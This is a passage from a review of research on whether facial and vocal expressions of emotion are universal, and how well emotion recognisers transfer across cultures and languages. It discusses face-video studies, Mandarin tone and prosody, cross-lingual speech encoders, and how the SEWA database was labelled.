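Both sides of the universality dispute can use these numbers. Supporters can point out that 35 of the 43 combinations (81%) occur in all five language groups, and that only two are confined to a single group. Sceptics can reply that those 35 are about 0.2% of the 16,384 possible combinations, so the evidence for sharing covers very little of what a face could do. The 0.2% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the total assumes that every muscle moves independently and includes odd combinations such as all 14 units at once. A small shared repertoire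 is also what we would expect to see if a set of expressions were universal.

The 81% figure depends on a cut-off. A combination with 10,000 English images and 100 Farsi ones counts as shared, even though a recogniser trained on one group would badly misjudge how common it is in the other. Seven of the eight culture-specific combinations appeared in the English group. Srinivasan and Martinez connect this with earlier research suggesting that Americans are more facially expressive, but English searches may have returned more pictures, making it easier for combinations to pass the cut-off. Because the word list began in English, the search was least likely to find expressions tied to feelings that English has no word for.

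The researchers also asked 150 people, 30 from each language group, to describe the 35 shared combinations in one to three words of their own. Participants had no list of options, so they could not answer by elimination as they could in the forced-choice studies. For 34 of the 35, the most common emotion word was the same in all five languages, after software had translated the answers and merged related words such as "irritated" and "anger". This is good evidence that recognition of emotion categories is partly universal, at least among internet users. But the most common word sometimes made up only a small share of the answers. For a lowered brow on its own, the most common word in every language was "sadness", which made up only about 22% of the answers.

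Seventeen combinations of facial movements conveyed happiness, five conveyed anger and one conveyed disgust, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that each emotion has a single facial expression. People also agreed on whether a face looked pleasant or unpleasant, even when the combination was specific to other cultures and uncommon in their own. They did not agree on how much arousal the 35 shared combinations conveyed. Minimal universality predicts agreement on both, so the arousal result is evidence against it, though perhaps weak evidence. People disagreed about arousal even within one language group, which suggests that still photographs convey it poorly in any culture.

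A simple classifier could separate pleasant-looking from unpleasant-looking combinations with 95.34% accuracy, which may be the most encouraging result for a developer. Units 6 and 12 indicated a pleasant expression, and units 1, 4, 9 and 20 an unpleasant one. If that rule holds in natural conversation, a model trained on German smiles should estimate the valence of Chinese smiles fairly well, though it would still be wrong about the people who smile when they are frustrated.

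### Sixteen expressions and where they occur

*Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (Cowen and Keltner, 2020, with colleagues at Google) used six million public videos from 144 countries to test whether people in different countries use the same facial expressions in similar situations. For example, people could grin at weddings in one country and in moments of embarrassment in another.

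*Understanding Contextual Facial Expressions Across the Globe* (Cowen and Prasad, 2021) describes how neural networks were trained to label facial expressions in video. Raters first watched 186,744 YouTube clips, each one to three seconds long, and labelled the faces with emotion words. One network extracted features from the face in each frame, and a recurrent network learned to predict the raters' labels from how those features changed over time. The raters had used 28 categories, and the researchers kept the 16 that the network predicted best. A separate network identified each video's context, such as a wedding or a fireworks display, from its title, description and images.

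The first experiment covered 653 contexts in three million videos uploaded from mobile phones. For each of 12 world regions, the researchers calculated how strongly each of 16 expressions went with each context, which produced a table of 16 rows and 653 columns. The entry for awe and fireworks is high if awed faces are more common in that region's fireworks videos than in its other videos. The researchers then correlated the regions' tables with one another. They concluded that about 70% of the associations in each region were shared across the world, and that all 16 expressions had distinct associations preserved everywhere. Neighbouring regions tended to be more alike. Africa's associations, for example, were closest to those of the Middle East and less similar to India's.

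The 70% refers to pairings of an expression with a situation, though Anwar, writing for the University of California, describes it as the share of facial expressions that people in different cultures have in common. In the same article, Dacher Keltner says the result supports Darwin's theory that "expressing emotion in our faces is universal among humans". That goes further than the data, because nobody asked the people in the videos what they felt. In Scientific American's *A Smile at a Wedding and a Cheer at a Soccer Game*, Alan Cowen said that the team did not claim to infer feelings, and that the same expression at a sporting event might accompany a more pleasant experience in one culture than in another. The study therefore supports a version of the production claim in which similar situations produce similar facial expressions.

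The method also does not account for how strong an expression is. If people in two regions smiled at the same events, but those in one region smiled half as broadly, the regions' tables would be nearly identical. A recogniser trained on data from the more expressive region would still underrate smiles from the other.

### The circularity objection

All the raters who labelled the clips were English speakers in India. Lisa Feldman Barrett, who wrote a commentary accompanying the paper, told Scientific American that researchers must be careful not to build raters' beliefs into a model. She noted that these raters came from one culture and had to choose among emotion words such as "anger", with no option to describe a face as, say, a scowl. The circularity objection is that a network trained on their labels may find their categories wherever it is used, which would make the expressions look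 universal even if they aren't.

Trobrianders take the gasping face for a threat. If the raters called that face fearful, the network would score it as fearful in the Trobriand Islands too, and a researcher who only counted fearful faces would conclude that Trobrianders show fear as Indians do. But Cowen and Keltner also compared the contexts in which each expression appeared. If Trobrianders gasped during quarrels and everyone else gasped on roller coasters, the correlation between regions would fall, so a wrong name for an expression can't by itself produce 70% agreement.

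Circularity could inflate the agreement in other ways. If the raters had one word for two movements that another culture keeps apart, the network would learn to treat them as one, and the data would not show the cultural difference. The raters also saw the whole scene, with one face highlighted, so they may have chosen "triumph" partly because the person was in a stadium. The network received only the face, but it could still learn to associate "triumph" with helmets, face paint and floodlights, which look much the same in every country.

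As a partial safeguard, the researchers repeated the analysis on another three million videos, using only the accompanying text to identify 1,953 contexts, and found similar but slightly weaker consistency. This rules out the possibility that the context network used people's faces to identify contexts, but raters may still have used the contexts to label the faces.

The team also tested the network on 1,500 existing images and found that it performed equally well across demographic groups. But people had labelled those images with a similar set of expression words, so the test shows that the network applies the labels evenly to different kinds of faces, not that people in other cultures would choose the same labels. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado Boulder, also raised a concern about the four racial categories the researchers used to check for bias.

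A smaller experiment shows that a network does learn the peculiarities of its training faces. *Convolutional neural networks reveal differences in action units of facial expressions* describes networks trained on one of two databases of facial expressions, one developed in Sweden and the other in Japan. Each network classified faces from its own database accurately but did worse on the other database, where it often confused particular pairs of expressions. The Swedish-trained and Japanese-trained networks also relied on partly different action units. These results make it harder to treat a network trained in one country as neutral, but they can't show how differently Swedes and Japanese people express emotion, because the databases may also differ in how the photographers worked.

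### Separate ratings for each country

The most direct answer to the objection is to let people in each country supply their own labels. *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* (Brooks, Kim and colleagues, 2024) did this in China, Ethiopia, India, South Africa, the United States and Venezuela. The team included Cowen and Keltner, and the paper lists training on a single culture's ratings as a weakness of earlier work, including their own. It adds that the researchers had to discard many of the earlier network's outputs, which reflected raters' biases.

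The experiment began with 4,659 photographs of facial expressions. A total of 5,833 participants used webcams to photograph themselves copying some of these expressions, which produced 423,193 copies. They also reported what they thought the person in each original was feeling by choosing from 48 emotions and mental states and rating the intensity of each choice from 0 to 100. Another 7,957 people then rated copies made in their own country.

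Having people copy the expressions in photographs separates the facial movement from the person originally photographed. Suppose one original shows an elderly man scowling in the rain, and people call him angry partly because of his age and the weather. A student in Caracas and a shopkeeper in Addis Ababa then copy the scowl indoors. The researchers trained a network to predict the ratings of the original from the copies alone. Because they had assigned the photographs at random, the age, sex and surroundings of the person copying did not predict the ratings, so the network had to rely on the scowl.

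The network also had a separate output for each of the 48 concepts in each of the six countries, 288 in all. Its design did not link "anger" in the United States to the Spanish word for anger in Venezuela, or even to "anger" in India. If the same facial movement predicted anger in two countries, the ratings from those countries must have agreed.

Brooks and colleagues found 28 dimensions of facial expression, each a pattern of movement with a reliable meaning in at least one country. They describe 21 as largely universal. For 12 of those, such as anger, disgust, fear and sadness, people in all six countries used the most direct translations of the same word. For another four, the words were very close, such as "contemplation" in some countries and "doubt" in others. The remaining five, which include confusion and interest, followed the same pattern everywhere but were not statistically significant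 in Ethiopia, which had by far the fewest participants. A stricter count that excludes these five would give 16 of 28. People associated one of the seven expressions not described as largely universal with awkwardness in three countries, determination in Ethiopia and craving in Venezuela.

The average pattern across countries explained 63% of the variation in what the dimensions meant in each country (a correlation of 0.80). The other 37% combines real cultural differences, imperfect translation and sampling error, which the researchers could not separate.

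This largely answers the circularity objection. The 21 dimensions include 13 of the 16 expressions from the earlier video study, so most of those categories were not peculiar to raters in India. But participants still chose from a fixed list of concepts, which can raise agreement, as it did in the older judgement studies. People in three of the six countries used the same English words. The original photographs came mostly from earlier collections, and only 286 came from a search made specifically in China, so an expression common only in Ethiopia was unlikely to be included. The experiment also tested what faces mean to people who see or copy them, so it supports category recognition but provides little evidence about production. Independent replication would help too, since Cowen and Jeffrey Brooks work at Hume AI, which develops emotion-measuring software.

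The 2026 review *Data-driven psychophysical methods to diversify SIAs and address bias* instead favours reverse correlation as a remedy. This method, which Rachael Jack's team used, needs no existing photographs.

### Similar movements at different strengths

People's reports of their own feelings offer another check on circularity. In *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, researchers filmed people's reactions to videos. The expression network, again trained on ratings by English speakers in India, scored the faces, as did human raters in the United States. The researchers used these scores only to predict what participants said they felt. If the categories had fitted Japanese faces badly, the predictions for Japan should have been poor.

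When everyone's reactions to a video were averaged, the predicted and reported emotions correlated at 0.70 in the United States and 0.80 in Japan. For a single person's reaction, the correlations fell to 0.26 and 0.14. The lower figures are more relevant to emotion recognisers, which usually have to work with a single person.

A model trained in one country made worse predictions in the other, but normalising the expression scores, by subtracting each country's average and dividing by its spread, greatly improved them. For example, if smiles average 50 points with a spread of 20 in the United States, and 30 with a spread of 10 in Japan, an American smile of 70 and a Japanese smile of 40 both become +1, because each is one spread above its country's average. Most of the difference between the two countries was in the strength of expressions, with joy and disgust among those that were much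 weaker in Japan.

This result is hopeful for moving a recogniser between countries, because correcting a scale is much easier than learning new expressions. But only 61 Japanese people took part, and the researchers told all participants to react expressively. They also used self-reports from the target country to adjust for differences in how people used the emotion words, which a company with no Japanese labels could not do.

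### Movement in SEWA's six cultures

These studies all use photographs, public videos or recordings of people watching clips alone. *Multimodal Behavior Analysis and Impact of Culture on Affect* (Nourivandi, Aathreya and Canavan, 2024) also covers conversation. It measures how SEWA's British, Chinese, German, Greek, Hungarian and Serbian volunteers moved while they watched four adverts and while they discussed the last one. The measurements were the positions of 49 points on each face, the strength of the action units and the angle of the head.

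Serbian volunteers moved their faces most, and Chinese and Hungarian volunteers least. British volunteers had the weakest smiles, judging by units 6 (the cheek raiser) and 12. The Chinese volunteers had unusually high scores for unit 6, which Nourivandi and colleagues take as a sign of intense smiling. That is possible, but frequent broad smiles should also have moved the points on the face, and the Chinese faces moved little. The software may have mistaken the resting shape of some people's eyes for a raised cheek.

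The head measurements are even harder to interpret. British heads tilted down on average and Chinese heads tilted up, which could depend on where people put their webcams. The researchers counted 236 head shakes and only one nod among the Germans, which seems implausible for people chatting with a friend. They also set a separate threshold for each culture. Serbians had the lowest threshold and the most gestures, 457, so some of their apparent liveliness may come from the threshold. The researchers compared averages throughout without testing whether the differences were larger than chance would produce.

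They then trained a classifier to tell from a person's face which task the person was doing. They varied whose videos it learned from and describe this as incorporating culture into the classifier, but they never gave it the speaker's culture as an input. The table shows its percentage accuracy when trained on the other five cultures and when trained on different people from the same culture.

| Culture tested | Trained on the other five | Trained on the same culture |
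|---|---|---|
| British | 42.7 | 48.5 |
| Chinese | 47.1 | 50.9 |
| German | 44.7 | 51.5 |
| Greek | 49.6 | 56.0 |
| Hungarian | 45.1 | 50.1 |
| Serbian | 44.4 | 47.3 |
| Average | 45.6 | 50.7 |

Training on a mixture of all six cultures gave 48.1%. The same-culture models did best even though they were trained on far fewer people, which suggests that the recordings differ between the groups in some way. The difference need not be in emotional expression, since language and equipment differ too. The gain from same-culture training is also modest. Nourivandi and colleagues gained nearly as much, 3.6 to 4.8 points on average, by selecting the most expressive frames of each video instead of sampling evenly.

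Only the Greeks were easier to classify from the other cultures' videos than the Chinese volunteers, and only the Serbians gained less from a model of their own. This suggests that distance from Europe was not the main difficulty. However, the classifier identified tasks, and a model that estimates arousal and valence might rank the cultures differently.

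## Emotion in the voice and the effect of language

When an emotion recogniser built in Germany is used in China, both the language and the faces are different. People can smile without speaking, but speech conveys emotion and words through the same sounds, which languages use differently.

### What carries emotion in a voice

Emotion alters four main properties of speech: pitch, loudness, tempo and voice quality. Pitch depends on how fast the vocal folds vibrate. Voice quality, which can make a voice sound harsh, tense or breathy, depends on the balance of energy between low and high frequencies. Linguists call the pattern of pitch, loudness and timing across a phrase its prosody.

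Many of these changes start in the body. In *Emotional tones of voice affect the acoustics and perception of Mandarin tones*, Chang, Lee and colleagues (2023) explain that anger, fear and happiness arouse the sympathetic nervous system. The heart speeds up, the mouth dries and muscles sometimes tremble. Speech becomes loud and fast, with a lot of high-frequency energy. Sadness arouses the parasympathetic system, which slows the heart, and speech becomes slower and duller.

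This helps explain why the voice shows arousal better than valence. A woman who has just won the lottery and one who has just found her car vandalised are both highly activated, so both will probably speak louder and at a higher pitch than usual. In *Emotion Inferences from Vocal Expression Correlate Across Languages and Cultures*, Scherer, Banse and Wallbott (2001) suggest that intense joy, fear and anger may sound alike for this reason, and that the voice may have no cue to happiness as clear as a smile. An earlier experiment by Rainer Banse and Klaus Scherer did find vocal cues to valence, using a larger set of acoustic measurements. A recogniser can also detect valence from words such as "I got the job", whatever the tone of voice, but only in a language it has learned.

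Pitch also depends more on who is speaking than on how they feel. In *Speech Emotion Recognition Across Languages*, Geng, Han and colleagues (2026) measured average pitch in emotional recordings in Chinese, German and English. Emotion explained about 8% of the variation. The speaker's sex and language explained most of the rest, and sex had a far larger effect than language. A recogniser therefore has to compare a voice with that speaker's normal pitch, which may not be available. Emotion had a statistically significant effect on average pitch in the Chinese and German recordings but not in the English ones. This difference may be due to the recordings rather than the language, since a single professional actor performed all the German recordings, while the English ones came from conversations among ten speakers.

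### One pitch movement with two causes

Speakers also need prosody for grammar. In English, a rising pitch can turn "you're leaving" into a question. English and German speakers use pitch to emphasise a word, whereas French speakers stress a syllable by lengthening it and use pitch to mark word boundaries, as Bryant notes in *Vocal communication across cultures* (2022). In a tone language such as Mandarin, pitch also determines which word a syllable is. The syllable "ba" means "eight" with a high, flat pitch (Tone 1), "uproot" with a rising pitch (Tone 2), "grip" with a pitch that dips and rises (Tone 3) and "father" with a pitch that starts high and falls (Tone 4).

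In Mandarin, either the word or the speaker's emotion can cause much the same pitch movement. "Ba" said with a high, falling pitch may be a calm "father" or an angry "eight". Earlier research that Chang and colleagues cite found that anger tends to add a fall to a Mandarin tone.

Chang and colleagues tested how often this confuses native listeners. Professional actors spoke 12 Mandarin words in angry, fearful, happy, sad and neutral voices, within a sentence meaning "You say the word...". Then 36 listeners heard recordings by two of the actors and had to identify each word's tone. When the words were cut out of their sentences, listeners rarely made mistakes with those spoken neutrally, but they often took Tones 1 and 3 for Tone 4 in those spoken angrily. They did better when they also heard the sentence, probably because it let them hear how high and how angry the speaker's voice was throughout.

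The tone of a word interfered less with listeners' judgement of emotion than emotion did with their judgement of tone. In earlier experiments, people also recognised emotion equally well in Mandarin sentences with only Tone 1 words and in sentences with mixed tones. These results suggest that tone causes native speakers little trouble in judging emotion, because they know which falls in pitch belong to the words. A model trained on German has not learned this distinction, so it could classify every "father" as slightly angry because of the word's falling tone.

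Tone languages may also leave speakers less room to express emotion through pitch. In most of the comparisons that Chang and colleagues reviewed, pitch varied less with emotion in tone languages than in others. In one, emotion significantly changed pitch and loudness in Italian but not in Mandarin, where it changed duration instead. Another study, however, found more variation in Mandarin than in Japanese. If most of these studies are right, a model that learned from English to associate emotion with large swings in pitch would underestimate emotion in Mandarin, much as a model trained on broad American smiles would underestimate the emotion in Japanese ones.

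### How well people judge foreign voices

Scherer and colleagues played nonsense speech to 428 students in nine countries. Four German actors had recorded two sentences made of syllables from six European languages, so the words gave no clue to the emotion. One sentence was "Hat sundig pron you venzy". Listeners heard 30 recordings and chose among joy, sadness, fear, anger and neutral for each, so random guesses would be right about 20% of the time. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

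| Listeners | Anger | Sadness | Fear | Joy | Neutral | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 79 | 80 | 74 | 48 | 88 | 74 |
| Seven other Western countries | 77 | 72 | 70 | 44 | 72 | 67 |
| Indonesia | 64 | 58 | 38 | 28 | 70 | 52 |

Listeners in different countries also made similar mistakes. Error patterns correlated at 0.85 on average between pairs of countries, which strongly suggests that the listeners were responding to much the same cues.

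Joy scored lowest, although it usually scores highest in studies of faces. Scherer and colleagues use this result to answer the forced-choice objection, since joy was the only pleasant option and should have been easy to pick out by elimination. But this answer assumes that listeners could hear valence, and their low scores may mean they often couldn't. The choice of recordings also affected the score. Most listeners heard three of the six joyful recordings as neutral, and between 50% and 71% recognised joy in the other three.

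Accuracy generally fell as the listeners' language became less like German. English and Dutch speakers did slightly better than Italian, French and Spanish speakers, and the Indonesians did worst. The French-speaking Swiss were an exception, coming second. In pairwise comparisons between countries, only the gap between Germany and Indonesia was statistically significant, so the evidence for a gradual effect of language is weak. The Indonesians may also have been less used to this kind of test. The design favoured the Germans, because the researchers had chosen the 30 recordings partly on the strength of ratings by German students. The study included no recordings of Indonesian speakers, so it can't show whether Germans would have struggled just as much with Indonesian voices.

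Laughs and screams avoid most of these complications because they don't carry words. In *Universal vocal signals of emotion* (2009), Sauter, Eisner and colleagues played such sounds, made by English speakers, to 29 Himba and 25 British adults. Participants heard a story, such as one about someone being tickled, explained how the person felt, and then chose which of two sounds the person would make. The published test statistics imply that the Himba chose the predicted sound in about 83% of trials for amusement, 74% for disgust, 73% for surprise, 70% for fear, 65% for sadness and 64% for anger. They did no better than chance for achievement, relief and sensual pleasure. The British scored between 86% and 99% on all nine emotions.

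After correction for guessing between two sounds, the Himba scores imply that listeners recognised anger in about 28% of trials and amusement in about 66%.

In 2010, Disa Sauter and colleagues published a fuller version of the study, *Cross-cultural recognition of basic emotions through nonverbal emotional vocalizations*, which added sounds made by the Himba. Each group recognised the six basic emotions in the other's voices. When the Himba listened to other Himba, they recognised every emotion except relief, according to Penn State's course text. They evidently understood the stories about achievement and pleasure, so their trouble recognising these emotions in British voices suggests that the sounds themselves differ between the cultures.

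The team behind the Himba face-sorting experiment then ran a similar study and got a different result. Bryant reports that their Himba participants succeeded only when the two sounds differed in valence, whereas a re-analysis of the original data did not show that pattern. Bryant blames the newer study's method, because the researchers had not checked that participants understood the stories and some of the sounds were poor. American listeners, for instance, recognised the sound for triumph only 5% of the time. The same team later argued that people can learn emotions from the tasks that are supposed to test them. Hadza, American and Chinese participants matched sounds to several emotions that none of their languages has a word for, such as the urge to squeeze something cute. Bryant replies that a high-pitched squeal suits that story so well that people need not have learned anything.

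His criticisms weaken the failed replication more than they strengthen the original. But both studies fit the view that people anywhere can hear whether a laugh or a scream is pleasant, which suggests that the voice conveys valence poorly mainly in speech. In *Superior Communication of Positive Emotions Through Nonverbal Vocalisations Compared to Speech Prosody*, listeners in two distant cultures recognised most of 22 positive emotions better from brief non-verbal sounds than from the way someone spoke. Some later contests tested systems on recognising emotion from such sounds alone.

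The broadest evidence on the in-group advantage in the voice comes from a 2021 meta-analysis by Petri Laukka and Hillary Elfenbein. According to Bryant, it covered 37 studies, with speakers from 26 cultures and listeners from 44. People recognised emotion more accurately in voices from their own culture, and accuracy was lower the further apart the speaker's and listener's cultures were. Laukka and Elfenbein present this as support for dialect theory. But very few of the cultures were outside the rich, industrialised world, so the result describes differences among societies that already have much in common.

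The advantage is fairly small. In *Recognition of emotions in German laughter across cultures*, listeners from Poland and the United Kingdom were on average 6% more accurate than those from India and Hong Kong. In *Cultural differences in vocal expression analysis*, Canadian and Chinese listeners both identified about 60% of emotions correctly across English, Mandarin and Hindi, when guessing would have given 20%.

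### How a speech encoder learns emotion

In *Intra-, inter-, and cross-cultural classification of vocal affect*, Neiberg, Laukka and Elfenbein trained an early classifier to tell 11 acted emotions apart using hand-picked measurements of pitch, loudness, timing and voice quality. Its relative performance dropped by 26% when they tested it across cultures.

Most recent systems start from a pretrained speech encoder, a large network already trained on unlabeled speech recordings. During pretraining, the network learns to predict short hidden stretches of a recording from the sound on either side. To do this well, it has to learn regularities in speech sounds, voices and rhythm. WavLM Large, a widely used encoder from Microsoft, has 316 million parameters, or adjustable numbers, and learned from over 94,000 hours of speech.

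The encoder's first layers turn the sound wave into a series of short frames, each described by a list of numbers. The next 24 layers revise each frame's description using the rest of the recording. Developers adapt the encoder to emotion by adding a small output layer that converts these descriptions into a score for arousal or a category such as "angry". They then train on recordings labelled by raters, adjusting the parameters to bring the outputs closer to those labels.

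Some developers adjust the whole encoder. Others freeze it and train only the output layer, which needs less data and computing power. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a middle option that leaves each large matrix *W* in the encoder unchanged and adds a correction *BA*, the product of two thin matrices. If *W* is 768 by 768, it contains 589,824 numbers, while *B* and *A* together contain only 12,288 at rank 8.

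Geng and colleagues compared encoders of this type with people. They used two versions of wav2vec 2.0, a relative of WavLM, one pretrained on Chinese and the other on German. With the encoder frozen, they trained each version to recognise anger, happiness, sadness and neutral speech in its own language, then tested it in both. Six Chinese and six German listeners, none of whom had learned the other group's language, did the same task. The table gives the percentage of correct answers; guessing would give 25%.

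| Speech | Chinese listeners | German listeners | Model trained on Chinese | Model trained on German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 79.5 | 82.6 | 91.4 | 52.2 |
| German | 73.3 | 91.7 | 62.8 | 98.9 |

In this balanced design, people scored on average about 8 points higher in their own language than in the foreign one, and the models about 38 points higher. Some of the models' loss came from the change of speaker rather than language. All the German recordings came from one actor, so the model that scored 98.9% was tested on the same voice it had trained on.

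The encoders transferred surprisingly well between languages when only their output layers were retrained on emotion in the new language. The encoder pretrained on Chinese scored 98.5% on German, and the one pretrained on German scored 84.2% on Chinese. The frozen encoders' descriptions therefore contained enough information about emotion in either language, and the main problem was that the link between description and emotion learned in one language did not fit the other. LoRA and similar small corrections, trained only on the original language, raised cross-language scores to at most 70.7% on German and 58.5% on Chinese, still below those of the human listeners.

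### From English to Taiwanese Mandarin

An acted corpus with one speaker represents ordinary speech poorly. Halmai and Gosztolya (2026), in *How Language-Independent Are Emotional Attributes?*, used two much larger collections of natural recordings, MSP-Podcast in English and BIIC-Podcast in Taiwanese Mandarin. Both collections use the same protocol for rating clips, which removes one common source of confusion. Raters scored each clip from 1 to 7 for arousal, valence and dominance (how much in control the speaker seems).

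Halmai and Gosztolya wanted to know how much Mandarin speech a developer needs when they already have plenty of English speech. They trained WavLM Large on 104 hours of English, then trained it further on 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 hours of Mandarin. For comparison, they trained other models on the same amounts of Mandarin without the English stage, and one on all 102 hours of Mandarin. They repeated each training five times from different random starting points and averaged the scores.

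They scored the models partly by the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC), which measures agreement between predictions and labels. A CCC of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it also falls when predictions are too high or too low on average, or spread too widely or narrowly. The table compares the model trained on about 100 hours of Mandarin with the best adapted model on 22.5 hours of test recordings.

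| Dimension | CCC, 100 hours of Mandarin only | CCC, English then Mandarin | Hours of Mandarin used to adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arousal | 0.554 | 0.548 | 10 |
| Valence | 0.271 | 0.274 | 20 |
| Dominance | 0.087 | 0.112 | 10 |

For arousal, 10 hours of Mandarin after the English training worked as well as 100 hours without it. The small difference in CCC was not statistically significant, and the model trained first on English had a slightly but significantly higher ordinary correlation (0.624 against 0.606). Even 2 hours of Mandarin were enough to match the 100-hour model on arousal, but matching it on valence took 20 hours. With only 1 or 2 hours of Mandarin, starting from English gave significantly better results on all three dimensions than starting without it.

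Halmai and Gosztolya compared versions of each model on a development set, a separate batch of recordings. The English model with no Mandarin training scored only about 0.05 to 0.1 below the 100-hour Mandarin model there, and the gap was roughly the same for arousal as for valence. These results don't clearly show that arousal sounds the same everywhere while valence doesn't, though Halmai and Gosztolya say something close to this about the development set. The adapted models never beat the 100-hour model on valence, and on ordinary correlation they were always significantly worse. But valence was hard to predict even for the model trained entirely on Mandarin. They suspect this is because WavLM learned mostly from English speech, though they admit that this is difficult to check.

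A valence score of 0.27 is also low in absolute terms, so with 20 hours of Mandarin the adapted model only matched a weak competitor. The dominance result is even less informative because the scores were close to zero. The only explanation the researchers could suggest was possible errors in the labels.

The study probably understates how much labelled Mandarin a developer would need. The saving is still large, but the "2 hours" covers only the training data. The researchers also used a development set containing 22 hours of rated Mandarin to choose the best version of every model. A team with only 2 rated hours in total would have far less data for that choice.

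Upadhyay, Busso and Lee (2025), in *Speaker Style-Aware Phoneme Anchoring for Improved Cross-Lingual Speech Emotion Recognition*, used the same two collections. They grouped speakers who express each emotion in similar ways, then used these groups and the speech sounds to align English with Mandarin. Their method transferred better than the methods they compared it with, which suggests that some of the loss comes from differences in pronunciation and personal style that a model can learn to account for.

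### Many languages, and whether related ones help

Results from two languages can't establish how transfer works in general, and larger benchmarks are only beginning to provide that evidence. EmoBox, a 2024 benchmark, covers 32 datasets in 14 languages. According to Halmai and Gosztolya, its developers tested models within and across datasets after reducing the labels to angry, happy, neutral and sad. Halmai and Gosztolya add that most studies with several languages never test across datasets and only report a score for each, perhaps because it is hard to convert different emotion categories into a shared set. A high average score over many languages is therefore not evidence that a model would work in a language it hasn't been trained on.

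Newer work uses large audio-language models, which take in sound and produce text. *VoxEmo* (2026), a benchmark for such models, cites emotional speech collections in Amharic, Bangla, Persian, Polish, Thai and Turkish. *Multilingual Emotion Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings of persistent problems across languages on EmoBox and systematic differences between how people and models transfer. It also cites a 2026 finding that the units in a multilingual encoder whose activity is associated with emotion in one language don't show that association in others. If that holds widely, training one encoder on many languages doesn't by itself give it a shared representation of emotion.

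Scherer's ranking of countries and some of the tests that the AVEC organisers cited in 2018 suggest that developers who lack recordings in the target language could use recordings in a related one. Geng's experiment is weak evidence against this. English is much closer to German than to Chinese, but after training on English emotion labels, the encoder pretrained on German reached only 62.4% on English emotion, while the one pretrained on Chinese reached 65.5%. The two encoders may have differed in other ways, so this shows only that a more closely related language doesn't always give better results.

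Research on other speech tasks is just as mixed. *Evaluating the Effect of Linguistic Relatedness on Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) notes that text models transfer better between related languages, but that findings for speech recognition conflict. *Quantifying Cross-Lingual Transfer in Paralinguistic Speech Tasks* (2026) measured how training on each of 44 languages affected results in every other. The language hardly mattered for recognising a speaker's gender but mattered a lot for verifying a speaker's identity, where any benefits were often between languages of the same family.

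Emotion could resemble either task, and the answer may differ between its dimensions. The nearest comparison is probably emphasis, which speakers also convey through prosody. In *Do Speech Emphasis Models Generalize across Languages and Emotions?*, Wei, Aneja and colleagues (2026) recorded 10,000 expressive utterances in seven languages. Models trained on one language detected emphasis less well in languages with a very different structure, but they still worked well when speech changed from calm to excited. Training on several languages at once made them considerably more robust.

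Neither Hungarian nor Chinese is related to German, so language relatedness offers little help to AVEC's German-trained systems with either language. Unlike Hungarian, Chinese uses pitch to distinguish word meanings. If voice models did worse on the Chinese speakers than on the Hungarians, this could be one reason, along with any difference in how the two groups express emotion.

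## How recordings are labelled and predictions are scored

A recogniser may also score worse on Chinese speakers because of how people labelled the recordings, or because of the formula that compares its predictions with those labels. Both problems can arise in SEWA, the database used in the AVEC cross-cultural contests.

### The speakers in SEWA

The SEWA team recorded 398 people from six cultures (Kossaifi, Walecki and colleagues, *SEWA DB*, 2019). The participants watched four adverts of about a minute each: a violent one for a domestic violence hotline, a witty one for a small car, an abstract one for a perfume, and one for a tap that turns on at a touch. The researchers chose adverts without dialogue so that people in every country would understand them in much the same way. The participants then discussed the tap advert in pairs of friends or relatives for up to three minutes.

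*SEWA Database* (Shen and Pantic, 2016) gives an earlier count of 408 participants, of whom 231 said they were extremely familiar with their partner and 9 said they were not familiar. Friends probably hide less from each other than strangers do, so display rules may matter less in these conversations than in a job interview. The topic, a tap, also rarely provokes fear or grief, so a high score on SEWA is little evidence that a recogniser can handle strong emotion.

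| Culture | People | Women | Aged 18 to 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| British | 66 | 33 | 34 |
| Chinese | 70 | 34 | 44 |
| German | 64 | 25 | 41 |
| Greek | 56 | 22 | 18 |
| Hungarian | 70 | 44 | 44 |
| Serbian | 72 | 39 | 22 |

The groups differ in sex and age as well as culture. Women made up 39% of the German volunteers but 63% of the Hungarians, so a voice model trained on the Germans and tested on the Hungarians is trained on mostly male speakers and tested on mostly female ones. Geng and colleagues found that a speaker's sex affects average pitch far more than language does. Of the Chinese volunteers, 63% were under 30, compared with 31% of the Serbians.

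### Rating with a joystick

SEWA's raters watched a recording and pushed or pulled a joystick as the speaker's emotion seemed to change. According to the documentation on the SEWA website, the computer logged the joystick's position 66 times a second, on a scale from −1000 to 1000. Raters judged arousal, valence and liking in separate passes, because following all three at once would have been too demanding. Liking is how positive or negative an attitude the speaker expresses towards what they are discussing, such as the advert or the tap.

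SEWA has two sets of labels. One covers 538 clips of 10 to 30 seconds, about 90 per culture. Five raters from the speaker's own culture judged each clip. The researchers aimed for 15 clips per culture in each of six categories: high arousal, low arousal, positive valence, negative valence, liking and disliking. Because of this balancing, the clips can't show whether Chinese speakers were calmer overall than Serbian ones.

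Raters judged each short clip from the sound alone, then from the picture alone, and then from both. Their labels differed greatly across these three conditions. A simple model that Kossaifi and colleagues trained on facial measurements predicted valence with an average CCC of 0.32 when the raters had seen only the picture, but 0.11 when they had heard only the sound. A face model's score therefore depends partly on how much the raters relied on the face.

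The contests used the other set of labels, which covers whole conversations. Six German, five Hungarian and six Chinese native speakers rated the conversations of their own group. The German raters were three women and three men aged 20 to 24 (Ringeval, Pantic and colleagues, 2017, *AVEC 2017*), but more than a third of the German speakers were 30 or older. So even though raters and speakers came from the same country, the German labels reflect how people in their early twenties see others who may be much older.

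The contest labels contain ten values per second, so the nearly three hours of German conversation provide over 100,000 labels for each scale. These labels cover only 64 speakers and come from only six raters.

### From several traces to one label

Each rater produces a trace, a curve of joystick positions over time, and researchers have to combine the traces into one gold standard. The first difficulty is that raters react at different speeds. If a woman laughs at second 10, one rater's trace may peak at second 11 and another's at second 14. Averaging the two produces two low peaks instead of one high one, and a recogniser trained on that average learns to connect the laugh with the wrong moments.

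The simplest correction is to shift the labels back by a fixed amount. In *An Investigation of Cross-Cultural Semi-Supervised Learning for Continuous Affect Recognition*, Mallol-Ragolta, Cummins and Schuller shifted the SEWA labels by 2.4 seconds. For the 2017 contest, which used only the German recordings, Ringeval and colleagues instead delayed the measurements of face, voice and words. They tried delays from 0 to 5 seconds and kept the one that gave the best predictions on a development set.

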